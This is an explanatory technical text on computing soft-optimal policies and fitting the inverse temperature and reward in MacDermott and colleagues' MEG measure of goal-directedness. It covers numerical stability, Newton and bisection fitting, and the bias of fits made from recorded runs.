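Setting this equal to W′ gives the linear system in step 2. *Bridging the Gap between Newton-Raphson Method and Regularized Policy Iteration* (2023) proves the equivalence for a wider class of bonuses.

In the corridor at γ = 0.9 and β = 1, starting from W = 0, the largest error falls from 12.8 to 0.415 after one step, 0.008 after two and less than 10⁻⁶ after three. Ordinary backups take about 155 sweeps to bring the error below 10⁻⁶.

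Cen and colleagues prove two rates for soft policy iteration. From any starting policy and at every temperature, each step multiplies the error in Q by at most γ. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes at most about log(γD/ε)/(1 − γ) steps, where D is the initial error. In the worst case, this is no better than soft value iteration. Close to the solution, convergence becomes quadratic, meaning each step roughly squares the error. The number of further steps grows only as log log(1/ε), so going from six correct digits to twelve takes about one more step.

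Quadratic convergence is guaranteed once the gap in W, averaged over the states the agent visits in the long run, falls below (1 − γ)μ/(4γ²), where μ is the fraction of time the soft-optimal agent spends in its least-visited state. In these units, β affects the condition only through μ, which can become tiny when a sharper agent rarely visits some states. The condition is also conservative. In the corridor, it requires a gap below 0.0012, which the calculation reaches only at the third step, although the error had already fallen fiftyfold at the second.

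Cen and colleagues also show that if each policy evaluation has an error of up to δ, the iteration still converges at first, but the final error in Q may be as large as 2γδ/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99 this is almost 20,000 times δ, so an analyst who solves the linear system approximately should tighten the tolerance in the last steps. Bray shows that the system also becomes more sensitive to small errors as γ approaches 1, but the corresponding system for value differences does not if P is ergodic.

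Each step takes much more computation than a sweep. Solving a dense system takes about S³/3 multiplications, or 21,000 on the 4 by 10 grid, as many as 67 sparse sweeps. Three or four such steps therefore take less computation than 2,000 sweeps but more than 15. On the 100 by 100 grid, a dense solution would take as much computation as four million sparse sweeps, so the linear system needs a sparse or iterative solver.

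A compromise is to evaluate each policy approximately by looking M steps ahead under it. *Bridging the Gap between Newton-Raphson Method and Regularized Policy Iteration* proves that the error eventually shrinks by a factor of γ^M per round. The extra steps require less computation than full backups because they use one transition matrix instead of one per action and compute no exponentials. With a dense table, four actions and M = 20, a round takes about 27S² multiplications, compared with 80S² for twenty full backups.

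Rust used both methods in sequence, and *Nested Fixed Point Maximum Likelihood Algorithm* lists contraction iterations and Newton–Kantorovich iterations among the program's methods. The contraction iterations are ordinary backups, which take little computation and make steady progress from any starting point. The Newton–Kantorovich iterations are the linear solutions described above, which are worth the extra computation once the values are close to the solution. Newton's method can fail when it starts far from a solution, but Cen and colleagues' first result rules this out for soft backups with γ below 1, so the reason to begin with backups is speed. If the policy has already settled by the time the switch is due, an analyst who needs only log-probabilities can skip the Newton steps.

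## How are overflow, underflow and rounding errors avoided?

The soft backup takes exponentials, which can easily fall outside the range of numbers a computer can store. In double precision, the usual format for scientific work, exp(x) overflows to infinity when x exceeds about 709.8. In the corridor with a reward of 100 and β = 10, the exponent for a rewarded step is 1,000, so the naive formula gives W = log ∞ = ∞ and a probability of ∞/∞, which a computer records as NaN ("not a number"). Sums and products that include a NaN are also NaN, so one overflow can invalidate the whole backward pass.

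Ordinary test problems also reach this range. CliffWorld, the grid in which MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG, gives a reward of 10 for every step in the goal square. With 50 decisions, an agent that reaches that square in about ten steps earns nearly 400, so β = 2 is enough to cause overflow.

Very negative exponents cause underflow. For example, exp(−800) rounds to zero, and if this happens to every action in a state, W becomes log 0 = −∞. Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2020), in *Accurately Computing the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, list the properties of each number format that determine these limits:

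| Format | exp(x) overflows above | exp(x) rounds to zero below | Largest relative rounding error, u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half precision | 11.0 | −17.3 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Single precision | 88.7 | −104 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Double precision | 709.8 | −745 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

### Subtracting the largest exponent

The remedy is to take a common factor exp(a) out of the sum:

log Σ exp(x_i) = a + log Σ exp(x_i − a).

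If a is the largest exponent, the largest term becomes exp(0) = 1 and the others lie between 0 and 1. The sum lies between 1 and the number of actions, so it can't overflow or round to zero. Individual terms may still underflow, but terms that small would not visibly change a sum of at least 1.

For example, suppose three actions have exponents of 1,000, 998 and 200. Subtracting 1,000 from each leaves 0, −2 and −800, whose exponentials are 1, 0.135 and (after rounding) 0. These add up to 1.135, whose logarithm is 0.127, so W = 1,000 + 0.127 = 1,000.127.

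Blanchard and colleagues show that shifting does no real harm to accuracy, although most digits may cancel when the largest exponent is negative, because the formula then adds a negative number to a positive one. For n exponents with log-sum-exp y, they bound the relative error of the naive formula by about (|y| + n + 1)u/|y|, and that of the shifted formula by about |y + n − x_min|u/|y|, where x_min is the smallest exponent. The second bound is larger when x_min is far below the rest, but such a term adds almost nothing to the sum, so its error hardly matters. Both bounds become large when y is close to zero, which is harmless here because the error in a log-likelihood depends on the absolute error in W.

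They also tested the formulas in half precision on 2,500 sets of ten exponents from a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. The naive formula overflowed on 475 sets, and the shifted formula on none. The two formulas had identical errors on 92% of the remaining sets. *Accuracy of Log-Sum-Exp*, by Marché and Bonnot, gives a computer-checked proof of an error bound for a concrete implementation.

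### Computing log-probabilities directly

In the example with three actions, the log-probability of the third is 200 − 1,000.127 = −800.127. Code that computes the probability first gets exp(−800.127), which underflows to 0, and taking the logarithm afterwards gives −∞. If the system being scored takes this action once in a million decisions, its expected log-likelihood should fall by 0.0008 nats per decision, but it becomes −∞ instead. Code that sums over all actions should skip those the system never takes, because multiplying 0 by −∞ gives NaN.

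Multiplying probabilities along a run causes the same problem. If a policy chooses uniformly among four actions, the product rounds to zero after 538 decisions, even in double precision. *Log Sum of Exponentials for Robust Sums on the Log Scale* notes that a log density of −800 is not unusual even for a modestly sized data set.

When an analyst does need probabilities, for example to compute occupancies, two common formulas are to divide each shifted exponential by their sum or to compute exp(x_j − y), which avoids the division. Blanchard and colleagues find the division-free formula less accurate and recommend against it, although version 1.4.1 of the Python library SciPy used it. It is less accurate because a computer stores y with a rounding error proportional to its size, and an absolute error in the exponent becomes a relative error in the probability. Without shifting, their error bound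 is (n + 3)u with division and (|y| + max|x_j − y| + n + 2)u without it. For four equally good actions and y = 139, these bounds are 7u and about 146u.

Subtracting a stored W from an exponent introduces the same rounding error into a log-probability. Suppose two actions have exponents of 13,863 and 13,862. The exact W is 13,863.31326, but single precision stores it as 13,863.31348, which makes both log-probabilities too low by 0.0002 nats. Over 1,000 such decisions, the error would reach 0.2 nats. We can avoid it by not adding the largest exponent back:

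log π(a_k|s) = (x_k − a) − log Σ exp(x_i − a).

A small rounding error remains, which Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) trace through standard machine learning software in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*. The largest term in the sum is exactly 1, and if the other terms are small enough, adding them leaves the sum at 1 and the best action's log-probability rounds to 0. This happens when the best exponent exceeds the log-sum-exp of the others by more than 16.6 in single precision or 36.7 in double. With exponents of 9, −9 and −9, for example, single-precision software returns 0 instead of −3 × 10⁻⁸. Software can avoid this by leaving the largest term out of the sum and passing the sum of the rest, s, to the library function log1p, which computes log(1 + s) accurately for small s. Blanchard and colleagues' recommended algorithm also does this.

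An error of at most 6 × 10⁻⁸ nats per decision hardly affects a score. It can matter when software fits a model by automatically differentiating the log-probabilities, because the gradient for the best action rounds to zero while the gradients for the other actions do not. Barron and colleagues show that this imbalance causes sudden jumps in the training loss of neural networks, and that their fix removes the jumps.

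### Small inverse temperatures

When β is small, the soft value V consists mostly of the entropy bonus. With four actions the bonus is close to log 4/β per decision, so V is about log 4/(β(1 − γ)). At γ = 0.99 and β = 0.01 this is about 13,900, while the scaled value W = βV is about 139. For small negative β, V is large and negative, but W varies smoothly through β = 0, where it equals 138.6.

Scaling doesn't in itself reduce rounding errors, because floating-point errors are proportional to the size of the number. At β = 0.01, the error in V is about a hundred times larger than the error in W, but multiplying by β makes them the same size. Scaling does remove the special case at β = 0, and it makes a given stopping tolerance correspond to the same accuracy in the log-probabilities at every β. It also makes the values for one β a better starting point for the next. If rewards lie between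 0 and 1, reducing β from 0.02 to 0.01 changes V by about 6,900 but W by at most 1.

### Small differences between large values

W can also become large, because (log 4)/(1 − γ) grows as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.9999 this term is about 13,900, and single-precision numbers of that size are about 0.001 apart. At β = 0.01, two actions whose rewards differ by 0.04 have exponents that differ by only 0.0004. The exponents may therefore round to the same number, in which case the model agent would choose the two actions with equal probability.

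Rounding errors of up to δ per sweep can also accumulate to as much as δ/(1 − γ), by the contraction argument. With δ = 0.0005 and γ = 0.9999, this is 5 nats, although any part of the error that all states share does not affect the policy. Double precision solves most such problems because it spaces neighbouring numbers near 13,900 only 2 × 10⁻¹² apart. Many machine learning libraries default to single precision, so the setting is worth checking.

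The other remedy is relative value iteration, which subtracts the value of a reference state from every W after each sweep and leaves the policy unchanged. Kang notes that the overall level of the values is similarly arbitrary in an economic model. If the model's random terms have their standard mean of 0.577 instead of 0, every action value at γ = 0.99 rises by 57, and the policy stays the same.

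The subtraction has to happen in every sweep because digits lost in storing a large number can't be recovered later. An analyst who also needs W can keep a running total C of the amounts subtracted, discounted by γ at each step. If c_t is the amount subtracted at step t, then C_t = γC_{t+1} + c_t, and adding C_t to the stored values gives W_t.

The subtraction must also apply to terminal states. If the code holds a terminal state's value at 0 while lowering every other value, it overstates the relative value of ending the episode. Storing the terminal state as an ordinary state with one action and no reward avoids this, because the code then lowers its value along with the others.

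### Forbidden actions

Some actions may be illegal in some states, such as moving a blocked piece in a board game. Setting an illegal action's exponent to −∞ gives it a weight of zero, which removes it from the sum. The code should do this after multiplying the reward by β, because a reward of −∞ would give NaN at β = 0 and an exponent of +∞ at negative β. A large finite penalty, such as −10⁹, also fails because it has no effect at β = 0 and makes the illegal action the most probable one at negative β.

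A state with no legal actions needs a separate check. Its largest exponent is −∞, so the shift computes −∞ − (−∞), which is NaN. If the episode ends there, the state should have a single dummy action. If the model agent must never enter the state, W = −∞ is correct, and it also forbids any action that might lead there. But with a dense transition table, the backup for an action that can't lead there multiplies −∞ by a probability of zero, which also gives NaN. A sparse table avoids these products because it doesn't store the zeros.

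Forbidding actions can also make the policy at β = 0 non-uniform. Suppose the corridor walker may not step left in cell 1, and starts in cell 2 with two decisions. There are three legal sequences: left-right, right-left and right-right. At β = 0 the soft backup gives them equal probability, so the walker first steps right with probability 2/3 rather than 1/2. The MEG score can then be negative, just as when episodes end early. The simplest solution is to allow the illegal actions but give them no effect, like steps into the corridor's end walls, so that every state has the same number of actions. Where that would misrepresent the task, mellowmax restores uniform choice at β = 0 if n is the number of legal actions in each state. It does this by changing the entropy bonus, so its policies are no longer the highest-entropy ones that MEG requires.

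### Turning the backup into a matrix product

With deterministic transitions and γ = 1, we can avoid the log-sum-exp by working with z = exp(W), which obeys the linear recursion z_t = M z_{t+1}. Each entry of M is the sum of exp(β r(s,a)) over the actions that lead from one state to another. For the corridor at β = 1,

| From | To cell 1 | To cell 2 | To cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
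| Cell 2 | 1 | 0 | e |
| Cell 3 | 0 | 1 | e |

Starting from z = (1, 1, 1), one multiplication gives (2, 3.718, 3.718) and a second gives (5.718, 12.107, 13.825). The logarithms of the last three numbers, 1.744, 2.494 and 2.627, are the values of W with two decisions left.

Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* introduced a class of problems in which the same transformation works with random transitions. In these problems, the agent rescales the transition probabilities of an underlying random process instead of choosing from a list of actions, and it incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old. In an ordinary MDP, averaging z over random next states would produce the altered backup under which the agent takes the risky shortcut in RiskyPath. Discounting also rules out the linear form, because exp(γW) is z raised to the power γ.

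The linear form saves time because the exponentials don't change between sweeps, so they only have to be computed once. On a windless 4 by 10 grid with 50 decisions, it computes 160 exponentials instead of 8,000. But z grows quickly. In the corridor, each sweep multiplies it by about 3.57, so it overflows after about 70 sweeps in single precision and about 557 in double. To prevent this, we can divide z by its largest entry after each sweep and add the logarithm of that entry to a running total.

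This rescaling uses one shift for all states, which is not always enough. The log-sum-exp uses a separate shift for each state. With a reward of 100 and β = 10, M would contain exp(1,000), which a computer can't store. Subtracting 100 from every reward turns the rewarded entries into 1 and the others into exp(−1,000), which rounds to 0. With one decision left, both actions in cell 1 then have zero weight, so their probabilities are computed as 0/0. The shifted log-sum-exp correctly gives 1/2 for each.

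### A public implementation

For their experiments, MacDermott and colleagues adapted an algorithm from imitation, an open-source Python library for learning from demonstrations. The library's function mce_partition_fh runs soft backups over a fixed horizon. It stores Q and V without exponentiating them and uses SciPy's logsumexp, which subtracts the largest exponent before exponentiating, so a return of 1,000 does not cause overflow.

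The function then computes probabilities with the division-free formula exp(Q − V), which loses negligible accuracy in double precision. Underflow is a more serious risk for scoring, since an action 800 nats worse than the best gets probability zero. The function also returns Q and V, so the caller can use Q − V as the log-probability.

The function has no β argument, but the caller can multiply the reward by β beforehand. The function's V is then the scaled value W, and zero and negative β need no special treatment.

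The function has no way to mark individual actions as forbidden. Its reward array has one entry per state, so the caller would have to change the code to set a single action's exponent to −∞. Giving a whole state a reward of −∞ doesn't work either, because the zeros in the function's dense transition table would produce NaNs. When the library stores a policy, it checks that the probabilities in each state are non-negative and add up to 1. This check catches NaNs but not probabilities that have underflowed to zero.

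## How is the temperature fitted to a policy?

A policy's score for a known reward uses the β at which the model agent predicts the policy best. When γ = 1, this is the β at which the model agent earns the same expected return as the policy. MacDermott and colleagues find it by gradient ascent, which raises β when the model agent earns too little and lowers it when the model agent earns too much:

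1. Compute u, the expected return of the policy being scored, and choose a starting β and a step size α.
2. Run soft backups at the current β to get the soft-optimal policy.
3. Compute J, the expected return of the soft-optimal policy.
4. Replace β with β + α(u − J).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until β settles. The score is the log-likelihood at this β minus the log-likelihood of uniform choice.

For example, suppose a walker steps right with probability 0.9 in every cell of the corridor. Starting from cell 1 with two decisions, it must step right twice to earn anything, so u = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The model agent earns J = e^β/(e^β + 3). Setting J = 0.81 gives e^β = 12.79, so β = 2.55. The log-likelihood is then −0.695, compared with −1.386 for uniform choice, and the score is 0.69.

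At this β, the model agent steps right with probability 0.873 on the first move and 0.927 from cell 2, while the walker's probability is 0.9 both times. A model with the walker's own probabilities would score 0.736.

### The gradient and the curvature

The update in step 4 comes from differentiating the log-likelihood. With γ = 1, the soft values cancel along a path, so the expected log-likelihood is

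L(β) = βu − E[W_0(s_0)].

The derivative of W_0 with respect to β is the model agent's expected return, because differentiating the soft backup gives the recursion for J. Therefore

L′(β) = u − J.

Rahme and Adams (2019) obtain the same derivative for deterministic MDPs in *A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning*. In their terms, exp(W_0) is a partition function, and the expected return is minus the average energy.

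To get the second derivative, let G_t(s,a) be the model agent's expected return from step t onwards if it takes action a in state s. As β rises, log π_t(a|s) changes at the rate G_t(s,a) − J_t(s), so probability moves towards actions with above-average returns. Since J_t(s) is the average of G_t(s,a) over actions, its derivative is

dJ_t(s)/dβ = Var_a[G_t(s,a)] + E[dJ_{t+1}(s′)/dβ].

The variance is over the model agent's choice of action, and the expectation is over its next state. Adding up the variances over the whole run gives

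L″(β) = −E[ Σ_t Var_a( G_t(s_t,a) ) ],

where the expectation is over the states the model agent visits. A variance can't be negative, so L is concave, as MacDermott and colleagues state. Gradient ascent therefore can't get stuck at a lower peak.

In the corridor at β = 1, the first decision contributes 0.122 to the curvature (the size of L″) and the second contributes 0.128. The total, 0.249, is the variance of the model agent's return. With random transitions, the curvature is smaller than this variance because it excludes the part caused by the transitions. If a step right from cell 1 fails with probability 0.2, the variance of the return at β = 1 is 0.231 and the curvature is 0.178.

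If the agent's actions can't affect the reward, every variance is zero, so L is flat and the score is 0. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, under their measure, a system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't influence.

### Step sizes, Newton steps and bisection

We can also use the curvature to choose the step size α. If R is the difference between the highest and lowest return a run can have, the variance of the return is at most R²/4, and so is the curvature. Gradient ascent with α ≤ 4/R² therefore never overshoots the best β.

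In the corridor, R = 1, so α = 4 is safe. In the CliffWorld grid, rewards range from −10 to 10 per step, so R could be as large as 1,000 over 50 decisions, and the safe α would then be only 4 × 10⁻⁶. Dividing all rewards by R before fitting makes α = 4 safe in any task.

Newton's method chooses its own step by dividing the gradient by the curvature:

β ← β + (u − J)/|L″(β)|.

The backward pass that computes J can also compute the curvature, using the recursion for dJ/dβ. Bisection is a third method. It starts with one β that gives too low a return and another that gives too high a return, then repeatedly halves the interval between them. This works because J never falls as β rises, which Pitis proves for discounted rewards and positive β by comparing the policies at two values of β. Each policy must be at least as good as the other at its own β.

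The table shows how many updates each method needs to find the walker's β to within 10⁻⁶. The first three methods start from β = 0.

| Method | Updates |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, α = 0.1 | about 900 |
| Gradient ascent, α = 4 | 14 |
| Newton's method | 4 |
| Bisection between 0 and 4 | 22 |

Newton's method is the fastest here, with successive values of 2.99, 2.47, 2.547 and 2.5486. But it can fail if it starts where the curvature is small. For example, an analyst who has just scored a very good walker might start from β = 5 to score one with u = 0.5. The first Newton step then goes to β = −19.7, and the second to more than 500 million.

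This happens because the curvature at the starting point is a poor guide to the curvature far away. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a property called pseudo-self-concordance, which limits how fast the curvature can change in relative terms. With a known reward and deterministic transitions, changing β by δ changes the curvature by at most a factor of e^(R|δ|). Newton steps of up to about 1/R are therefore reliable, but the failed step above was almost 25 times that length.

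A good general method is to keep an interval that contains the best β, try a Newton step, and bisect whenever the step would leave the interval. This needs no step size and is almost as fast as Newton's method.

### One table scores every policy

The score depends on a policy only through its expected return, and we can now say what it measures. Averaged over starting states, W_0 equals βJ plus the entropy of the model agent's policy. At the best β, J = u, so L is minus that entropy. The model agent has the highest entropy of any policy with return u, which gives

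MEG(π) = T log |A| − H_max(u),

where H_max(u) is the largest entropy attainable with expected return u. The score is therefore the amount of randomness that an agent has to give up to perform as well as the policy does. For the walker with u = 0.81, it is 1.386 − 0.695 = 0.691.

To score many policies, such as successive versions of a system in training, for the same reward, an analyst can run the backups once for a range of β and reuse the results. The table gives these results for the corridor. The last column is the score of any policy whose expected return equals J.

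| β | W at the start | J | Score at u = J |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.143 | 0.043 | 0.157 |
| −1 | 1.214 | 0.109 | 0.063 |
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.744 | 0.475 | 0.118 |
| 2 | 2.341 | 0.711 | 0.468 |
| 3 | 3.139 | 0.870 | 0.857 |
| 4 | 4.053 | 0.948 | 1.124 |
| 5 | 5.020 | 0.980 | 1.267 |

For a return between two rows, we compute βu − W_0 + T log |A| in each row and keep the largest result. With u = 0.81, the row for β = 2 gives 0.666 and the row for β = 3 gives 0.677. Both are slightly below the exact score of 0.691, because the score is a maximum over β and any single β gives a lower bound. If the rows are h apart in β and the best β lies within the table, the error is at most R²h²/32. This bound is 0.031 for the table above and 0.0003 for rows 0.1 apart.

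The slope of the score with respect to u is the best β. It is positive when u is above the return of a uniformly random policy and negative when u is below it, so the score rises as u moves away from that return in either direction. At β = 2.55, an error of 0.01 in u changes the score by about 0.025. The same error changes the score more for policies closer to optimal, so we need to know u more accurately for those policies.

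Because u is an average over starting states, uneven performance can lower the score. Suppose a mouse always finds the cheese when the cheese is on the left, but moves at random when the cheese is on the right. It finds the cheese three times in four, and its score is 0.13. Fitting β separately for each side would give scores of 0.69 on the left and 0 on the right, an average of 0.35. A single β assumes that the agent is equally rational in every situation, so an analyst who suspects otherwise may want to score the situations separately.

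### Optimal policies and infinite β

A walker who always steps right has u = 1, which the model agent can't reach at any finite β. The log-likelihood is −log(1 + 3e^−β), which approaches zero as β grows. MacDermott and colleagues note that in such cases their algorithm converges to the exact score but never reaches it.

Convergence is slow. When β is large, the gradient is about 3e^−β, so each update increases e^β by about 3α. After k updates, e^β is about 3αk, and the remaining gap in the score is about 3e^−β = 1/(αk). With α = 4, the gap is about 0.0025 after 100 updates, and reducing it to 10⁻⁶ takes about 250,000 updates. Logistic regression has the same problem when a straight line separates the two classes perfectly. As *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) explains, the loss then has no finite minimiser, and gradient descent makes the weights grow without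 bound.

Newton's method does much better because the curvature shrinks along with the gradient. In the corridor, each step adds about 1 to β and reduces the gap by a factor of about e. Starting from β = 0, the method brings the gap below 10⁻⁶ within 12 steps.

The limit can also be computed exactly. Ordinary value iteration finds the optimal actions in each state at each time step. A soft backup over only those actions, with all rewards set to zero, then gives W_0. The average of W_0 over starting states is the largest entropy that an optimal policy can have, and subtracting it from T log |A| gives the score. In the corridor, only one action is optimal at each step along the path, so W_0 = 0 and the score is the full 1.386.

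#### Tied optimal policies

If several policies are optimal, this calculation gives more probability to actions with more optimal continuations. Rahme and Adams illustrate this with a small decision tree. The first branch leads to a choice between two outcomes worth 1 each, the second to a single outcome worth 1, and the third to a single outcome worth 0. As β goes to infinity, the soft-optimal agent takes the first branch with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3.

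The uneven split makes the score depend only on the return. Each of the three optimal paths has probability 1/3, so a system that always takes the same path gets a log-likelihood of −1.10, whichever path it is. With an even split on the first move, a system that takes the second branch would get −0.69, while one that takes the first branch and always picks the same outcome would get −1.39. The system that takes the second branch would then look more goal-directed, even though both perform equally well.

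In a deterministic MDP with N optimal action sequences, every optimal policy scores T log |A| − log N. Easier tasks have a larger N, so an optimal policy provides less evidence.

### Policies that do worse than chance

If u is below the return of a uniformly random policy, the gradient at β = 0 is negative and so is the best β. The algorithm needs no change to handle this case. But if the code allows only positive values, for example because it stores log β, then β can only approach 0, and the score comes out as 0.

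Suppose a walker steps right with probability 0.1, the mirror image of the walker we scored above. Its expected return is 0.01, the best β is −3.50, and the score is 0.24, compared with 0.69 for that walker. Even a walker who always steps left, never earning the reward, scores only 0.29. Three of the four action sequences earn nothing and one earns the reward, so consistent failure is weaker evidence than consistent success. The mouse scored the same for finding and avoiding the cheese because its single decision had one way to succeed and one way to fail.

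An analyst can distinguish pursuit from avoidance by reporting the sign of β with the score, which matches the signed version that MacDermott and colleagues suggest.

### Why the units of the reward drop out

β and the reward enter the soft backup only as a product, so multiplying every reward by a nonzero constant, even a negative one, changes the best β but not the score. If we fix β, the score depends on the reward's units. The table shows what happens to the walker with u = 0.81 when we change the size of the reward in cell 3.

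| Reward in cell 3 | Score with β fixed at 1 | Score with β fitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 10 | −0.51 | 0.69 |

With a small reward, the fixed-β model predicts more mistakes than the walker makes. With a large reward, it predicts almost none, and the walker makes enough mistakes that the model predicts its actions worse than uniform choice does. A fixed β therefore tests for one particular level of competence, which depends on the units of the reward.

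MacDermott and colleagues point out that this would happen if we put a known utility function directly into the standard formula for inferring rewards. When rewards are inferred, fixing β does no harm because the algorithm adjusts the size of the reward during fitting. If the reward is already known, β has to be adjusted instead.

Pitis similarly concludes that a claim about the right temperature means nothing until the scale of the reward is fixed. Comparing fitted values of β requires the same caution, because the walker's β is 2.55 if the reward is 1 and 0.255 if it is 10. Multiplying β by R, the range of returns, gives a number that doesn't depend on the reward's units.

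### Fitting with a discount factor

When γ is below 1, matching expected returns maximises Gleave and Toyer's discounted likelihood rather than the ordinary likelihood. The discounted likelihood weights the log-probability of the action at step t by γ^t, so poor predictions of later actions lower it less. With γ = 0.9, an action that has probability 0.2 at step 20 counts as if it had probability 0.82.

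The earlier formulas also hold for this likelihood if their quantities are discounted. The gradient is the scored policy's discounted return minus the model agent's, and the curvature is the same sum of variances, weighted by γ^t. The uniform baseline becomes −log |A| times the sum of γ^t.

The gradient of the ordinary likelihood is instead the *undiscounted* return of the scored policy, minus the model agent's discounted return from the start, minus (1 − γ) times the sum of the model agent's discounted returns from each later state the scored policy visits. For the walker who steps right with probability 0.9, with γ = 0.9, the discounted likelihood gives β = 2.69 and the ordinary likelihood gives 2.67. The difference is negligible here but can grow in longer tasks, so anyone reporting a score should say which likelihood it uses.

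#### When the fit stays concave

Both likelihoods are weighted sums of log-probabilities over states. An analyst might also want other weights, for example to emphasise states that matter more. Consider an infinite-horizon task, give state s the weight w(s), and let P be the transition matrix under the scored policy. Substituting the formula for log π_β gives

L_w(β) = β Σ_s w(s) r_π(s) − Σ_s [ w(s) − γ(wP)(s) ] W(s).

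Here r_π(s) is the scored policy's average reward in state s, and (wP)(s) is the total weight that flows into s from all states in one step. The first term is a straight line in β. Each W(s) is convex in β, because it is the maximum over policies of β times the discounted return plus the discounted entropy, and a maximum of straight lines is convex. L_w is therefore concave if no bracket is negative:

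w ≥ γwP in every state.

In other words, each state needs at least γ times the weight that flows into it.

Discounted occupancies always satisfy this condition because they make the brackets equal the starting-state probabilities. The long-run fraction of time the policy spends in each state also satisfies it, because the brackets then equal (1 − γ)w. With a finite horizon, each state's weight at each step must be at least γ times the weight flowing into it from the previous step. The probabilities of being in each state at each step satisfy this, so the ordinary likelihood is also concave.

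Equal weights on all states may not satisfy the condition. Suppose ten entrances lead to one hall, and γ = 1. At each entrance, the agent can step into the hall or stay outside, where its remaining choice has no effect. In the hall, one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. We score a system that always enters and always earns the reward. At β = 0, each entrance adds 0.0625 to the second derivative of the log-likelihood, and the hall adds −0.25. With equal weights, the total is 10 × 0.0625 − 0.25 = 0.375, so the weighted log-likelihood is convex at β = 0. Weighting by occupancy would give the hall as much weight as all ten entrances together, and the total would be 10 × 0.0625 − 10 × 0.25 = −1.875.

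Testing a system once in every state and averaging the results weights the states equally. Without concavity, a β where the gradient is zero may not be the best one. Since β is a single number, the simplest safeguard is to evaluate the likelihood over a wide range of values.

### Fitting β to recorded runs

If an observer has n recorded runs instead of the policy, choosing the best β for those runs makes the estimated score too high on average, as it did for the mouse with a single recorded move.

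To see by how much, take a deterministic MDP and suppose the average return in the data is u + δ instead of u. If we kept the true best β, the log-likelihood would change by βδ, which averages to zero over many data sets. Refitting β adds about δ²/(2|L″|), which is never negative. If v is the variance of the policy's return in a single run, the average of δ² is v/n, so the bias is about

v / (2n|L″|).

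When the model is right, meaning that the policy is soft-optimal for some finite β, v equals the curvature and the bias is 1/(2n) nats. The same holds in the corridor for every imperfect walker, because the return there is always 0 or 1 and so its mean determines its variance. For the walker with u = 0.81, the exact bias with ten runs is 0.058, close to the predicted 0.05, and the average estimate is 0.749 instead of 0.691. With 100 runs, the bias is 0.005.

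This matters most for systems with low scores. A walker who tosses a coin for every move has a true score of 0, but its estimated score is never negative and averages about 0.05 when computed from ten runs. By standard large-sample theory, when the number of runs n is large, the estimate exceeds 1.92/n in about 5% of data sets. With 100 runs, a score below about 0.02 is therefore little evidence of goal-directedness.

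Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how much worse fitted reward weights predict new runs than the best weights do, for large samples and any number of adjustable weights. If β is the only weight, the model is correct and transitions are deterministic, a β fitted on n runs predicts new runs worse than the best β by 1/(2n) nats on average. Computing the score on the same runs used to fit β gives an overestimate. One remedy is to subtract 1/(2n) from the estimate. Another is to fit β on some of the runs and compute the score on the others, which gives a slight underestimate.

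#### Runs with random transitions

With random transitions, the formula βu − W_0 can be wrong on recorded runs, because the runs may have been luckier than average. In the icy corridor, a step right from cell 1 succeeds with probability 0.8, so even the best policy has an expected return of 0.8. A walker who always steps right has about an even chance of completing three runs without a slip. If that happens, the average return is 1, higher than any policy's expected return. As β grows, βu − W_0 then rises by about 0.2 per unit of β, so the estimated score is infinite. Adding up the log-probabilities instead gives at most 1.386, the correct maximum.

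The formula is also noisier in less extreme cases, because luck adds to the variance of the return but not to the curvature. If the walker in the icy corridor is soft-optimal with β = 1, the bias is 1.30/(2n) with the formula and 1/(2n) with log-probabilities.

Log-probabilities also have a drawback. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that fitting a reward by maximum likelihood need not be a convex problem when transitions are random, whereas matching returns is always convex. A single run in the icy corridor shows this. Suppose the walker steps right from cell 1, slips, and makes its second move from cell 1, where the choice doesn't matter. The log-likelihood of this run is convex for β below about 0.75.

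It is an open question whether any algorithm for learning rewards under random transitions can be both statistically optimal and fast. Fitting β to a known reward is much easier, since the search covers only one dimension. An observer with recorded runs can compute the backups on a grid of β values, add up the log-probabilities of the recorded actions for each value, and refine the search around the value with the highest total.

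## How is the reward fitted when the goal is unknown?

An analyst may suspect that a system has a goal without knowing what it is. For example, MacDermott and colleagues describe a content recommender that might be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown way. In such cases, the analyst chooses a class of candidate rewards, and the system's score is the highest that any reward in the class achieves.

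Suppose the reward for the mouse with one decision can depend only on whether it gets the cheese. Multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the score, so there are only three cases: the mouse prefers getting the cheese, prefers missing it, or is indifferent. With more outcomes there are infinitely many cases, and the analyst has to search among them.

### The algorithm

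Let r_θ(s) be the reward for entering state s, where θ stands for the adjustable parameters. With γ = 1, the search fits θ and β together:

1. Compute d_π(s), the expected number of times the scored policy enters each state. Choose starting values for θ and β, and a step size α.
2. Run soft backups with r_θ at the current β to get the model policy.
3. Compute d_model(s), the expected number of times the model policy enters each state.
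4. Compute g_β = Σ_s (d_π(s) − d_model(s)) r_θ(s), the difference in expected return used for a known reward.
5. Compute g_θ = β Σ_s (d_π(s) − d_model(s)) ∇_θ r_θ(s).
6. Replace β with β + α g_β and θ with θ + α g_θ.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until the likelihood stops improving, then subtract the log-likelihood of uniform choice.

For positive β, step 5 raises the reward of states that the system enters more often than the model does. The formula comes from differentiating the log-likelihood, β E_π[return] − E[W_0], with respect to θ. The derivative of W_0 is β times the model policy's expected sum of ∇_θ r_θ.

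The update line in the published algorithm reads θ ← β + α g_θ, a misprint for θ ← θ + α g_θ. As printed, it would discard the learned reward at every step and restart each parameter from β.

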